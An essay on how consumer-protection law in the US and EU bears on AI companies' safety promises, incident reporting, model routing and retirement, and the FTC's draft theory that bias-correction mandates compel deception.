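A 2004 privacy case suggests limits on changing a safety promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme *Hooked on Phonics*, had promised not to rent out customers' information. It then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had already collected. The FTC charged that applying the new policy to the old data was unfair. By analogy, a company can change a safety promise more freely for future customers than for people who have already relied on it, such as someone partway through an annual subscription. The analogy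 is imperfect because each Gateway customer had given the company something in return for its promise, while a company that promises to pause training doesn't owe the pause to anyone in particular.

The obstacle to an unfairness case would be the requirement of substantial injury. Dropping a promise harms nobody by itself, so the FTC would have to show that the weaker policy made some concrete harm likely. If a dangerous model did cause a disaster, people could not have avoided it by cancelling their subscriptions. The Hugging Face break-in is an easier case because something went wrong. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice".

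The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It must first obtain an order, and it can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The order has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data security programme, because it did not say what LabMD had to do. An order to make "adequately safe" models would probably fail for the same reason, while an order not to misstate test results would be much easier to enforce.

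California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, deals with weakened promises more directly. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without having to prove that a customer cared about the framework.

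### Whether liability makes companies less open

Consumer law can deter companies from testing and from publishing the failures they find. Published failures give regulators and plaintiffs evidence, and a company that tests less has fewer failures to publish.

Information about failures can quickly lead to lawsuits, as it did in September. On 26 September Axios reported that security researchers, along with OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, were looking into possible security incidents numbering in the tens of thousands. Two days later, Walker reported, Florida's attorney general cited the article when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The suit over Hugging Face followed the next day, about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of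 ChatGPT.

But Axios reported some incidents that had never been public, so silence did not protect the companies. Suppose publishing a failure costs a company $10 million in legal fees and settlements, while being caught hiding it costs $100 million. Hiding it is then cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Outside auditors and employees who talk to journalists raise that chance. The FTC's interest in METR could make companies even more reluctant to invite auditors in.

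A company that never runs the test is in a different position, because it has no results to hide. American advertising law partly closes this gap. A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so one that has not tested its model can't lawfully advertise test results or say that the model is safe for children. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general text. The resulting order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims.

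The best argument that liability improves safety claims is that without a penalty for false ones, careful and careless companies will both call their models safe, and customers will learn to ignore what they say. Liability makes the claim more expensive for the careless company. But it works only on specific claims, and a company can instead publish no numbers and say that it "takes safety seriously", which is too vague to be false. Liability therefore probably makes published figures more accurate but fewer. To get more of them, a legislature has to require publication, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks.

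### Protected incident reports

Another option is to let companies report accidents without creating evidence that can be used against them. Aviation has the best-known system. In 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

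The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. The programme has received more than two million reports, which have repeatedly revealed confusing charts and procedures. Flying has become much safer since the programme began, but for many reasons, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

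The NASA programme protects individuals. A separate FAA programme, which has a more mixed record, spares airlines a civil penalty if they promptly report a violation and fix it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying them for several days. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million. An AI company could misuse similar protection by reporting a dangerous model and leaving it online.

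Evidence from medicine suggests that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The finding also may not apply to state attorneys general, whose position differs from that of a patient who receives an apology and compensation.

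Legal protection doesn't help if nobody recognises the incident. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events in which care had harmed Medicare patients. Staff often didn't think the missed events needed reporting. AI companies similarly struggle to decide which of a model's thousands of strange actions in testing count as incidents.

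The United States is moving towards compulsory incident reports without the separation that made aviation's system work. In October 2026 President Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. Ferguson co-chairs that group, as Curi reported, while also heading the agency that is investigating the companies. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists, but a court can still order a company to produce its copy.

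A better rule could borrow from each system. Companies would send their reports to an agency with no power to punish them, and plaintiffs could not use those reports as evidence. Plaintiffs could still obtain the original logs, as patients can obtain their medical records under the 2005 patient safety law. A company would lose the protection if it left the problem unfixed or contradicted its own report in public. This would reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly without reducing the risk of false advertising.

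### Changing a model that people already pay for

Safety work sometimes means replacing a product that customers like. This is legally simplest before release and harder once a model is on sale. When OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor safety tests, nobody had bought it, so no consumer had lost anything.

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Subscribers who had selected GPT-4o, which many of them found warmer, noticed that GPT-5 was answering instead. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it planned to route such conversations. After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied message by message and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

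Under American law, the problem is the menu label, which expressly tells a user who picks "GPT-4o" and pays for access to it which model will answer. The complaints suggest that this claim was material. A blog post published weeks earlier might not correct the impression, because many subscribers would never see it. A notice beside the rerouted answer would correct it, so deception law leaves OpenAI free to reroute messages if it tells people plainly. The case for unfairness is weaker, since users who dislike the change can cancel and a more careful answer might save the life of someone who is suicidal.

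EU law requires more than disclosure. The table shows how the conditions in Article 19 of the 2019 directive on digital content apply to the routing and to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

| Condition | Routing of sensitive chats | Retirement of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason | User safety should qualify if the contract mentions it | OpenAI cited low use, which could count as an operational reason |
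| No extra cost | Met | Met |
| Clear information for the consumer | Doubtful, if users had to ask which model was answering | Probably met, if subscribers saw the announcement |
| If the harm is more than minor: notice reasonably in advance in a lasting form, such as an email, and 30 days to end the contract | Probably minor for most users, since the switch was temporary | Depends on how well the newer models replace it; OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice |

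The directive measures harm objectively, by what is normal for services of that type, so a user's grief at losing a familiar chatbot may count for little. A customer who ends the contract gets a refund for any remaining months they have paid for. The company can avoid this by letting the customer keep the old version at no extra cost, but that would defeat the purpose of the safety change if the old version is dangerous.

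Article 19 has no explicit exception for emergencies, but a company that discovers that its model encourages self-harm cannot wait two weeks after notifying users before it changes the model. The company could plausibly argue that "reasonably in advance" can mean very little time when lives are at stake. It could also plausibly argue that such a model falls below the quality and security that consumers can expect. The fix would then restore the service to what the contract requires, and Article 19 would not apply. No court appears to have tested either argument on a chatbot. The second argument would not cover precautions against risks that nobody has yet observed, and many safety changes are precautions of this kind.

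Promises about retiring a model can also cause trouble. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after protests, and Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. OpenAI later gave two weeks' notice, which some users would say fell short of that promise. The phrase is probably too vague to support a deception case. Still, a company that wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly should avoid promising a date.

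### The theory that state laws compel deception

The FTC has also developed a theory under which a safety measure could itself be deceptive. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump gave the agency 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). The FTC published a draft on 1 July 2026, more than three months late, after a 2-0 vote.

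The FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal is likely to mislead them, which federal law forbids. On this reasoning, a state law that makes the company do this conflicts with federal law, which prevails. The FTC Act contains no clause overriding state law, so the FTC relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a state law gives way to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme.

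The main target is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In the lending example, a model approved 66% of applicants from one ethnic group and 42% of the 2,500 from another. To equalize approval rates, a vendor would have to approve 600 more people from the smaller group. If the model had predicted repayment equally well for both groups, those 600 would be riskier borrowers. The FTC's concern is that a lender who thought it was buying the most accurate predictions would then have been misled.

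But the model may have underestimated the smaller group because it learned from few such borrowers. Correcting that would narrow the gap and improve the predictions. The National Consumer Law Center makes a similar point in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accusing the FTC of falsely treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy.

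The draft also weakens its own case for overriding state law, because disclosure prevents the deception. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that a company may steer its model's outputs if it tells users clearly and prominently, and not just in its terms of service. A vendor could therefore satisfy both laws by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling the lender, so the laws do not directly conflict. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). It rejected a drug company's claim that federal labelling rules prevented it from giving a warning that state law required, because the company could have added the warning and complied with both.

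Courts, not the FTC, would decide the point. The law firm BCLP notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue. This one is also not yet final. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* lists the end of the public consultation on 31 July as the last step.

### What the theory could mean for safety training

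The statement could discourage some safety work even as a draft. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC said companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may violate the ban on deception. A company that corrects bias to comply with the EU's AI Act could face questions from the FTC about the same change. Telling customers about the correction should satisfy both authorities.

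Spencer Fane reads the draft as leaving companies free to block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks. The draft's effect on other safety measures is less clear. Accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus may be truthful and legal, but nearly every developer trains its models to withhold them. A visible refusal misleads nobody, while quietly giving a vaguer answer is harder to defend. Anthropic's classifiers can steer a reply by adding instructions the user doesn't see, but announcing each intervention would help attackers learn what triggers it. A general notice that the system may limit answers on dangerous subjects seems a reasonable compromise, though the FTC would have to decide whether it was prominent enough.

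*Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC's premise rests on a misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems. Developers train every commercial chatbot to prefer some answers to others, so there is no unsteered version to compare it with. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects on constitutional grounds. Its *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the draft.

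The theory is partly sensible. If a company sold a medical chatbot as impartial but secretly trained it to favour one manufacturer's drugs, most people would call that deception, and existing law would cover it. The dispute is over whether training a model to reduce discrimination also counts as deception.

Colorado had already repealed its original rules by the time the FTC acted, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The FTC also directs its argument at the revised rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land. If Colorado enforces them against a company that altered its model and told its customers, the company would struggle to argue that federal law had forbidden it to comply. The FTC's theory threatens the October lawsuit against OpenAI even less, because the attorneys general are asking a court to punish allegedly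 false statements about safety, and the theory gives no company a right to make false statements.
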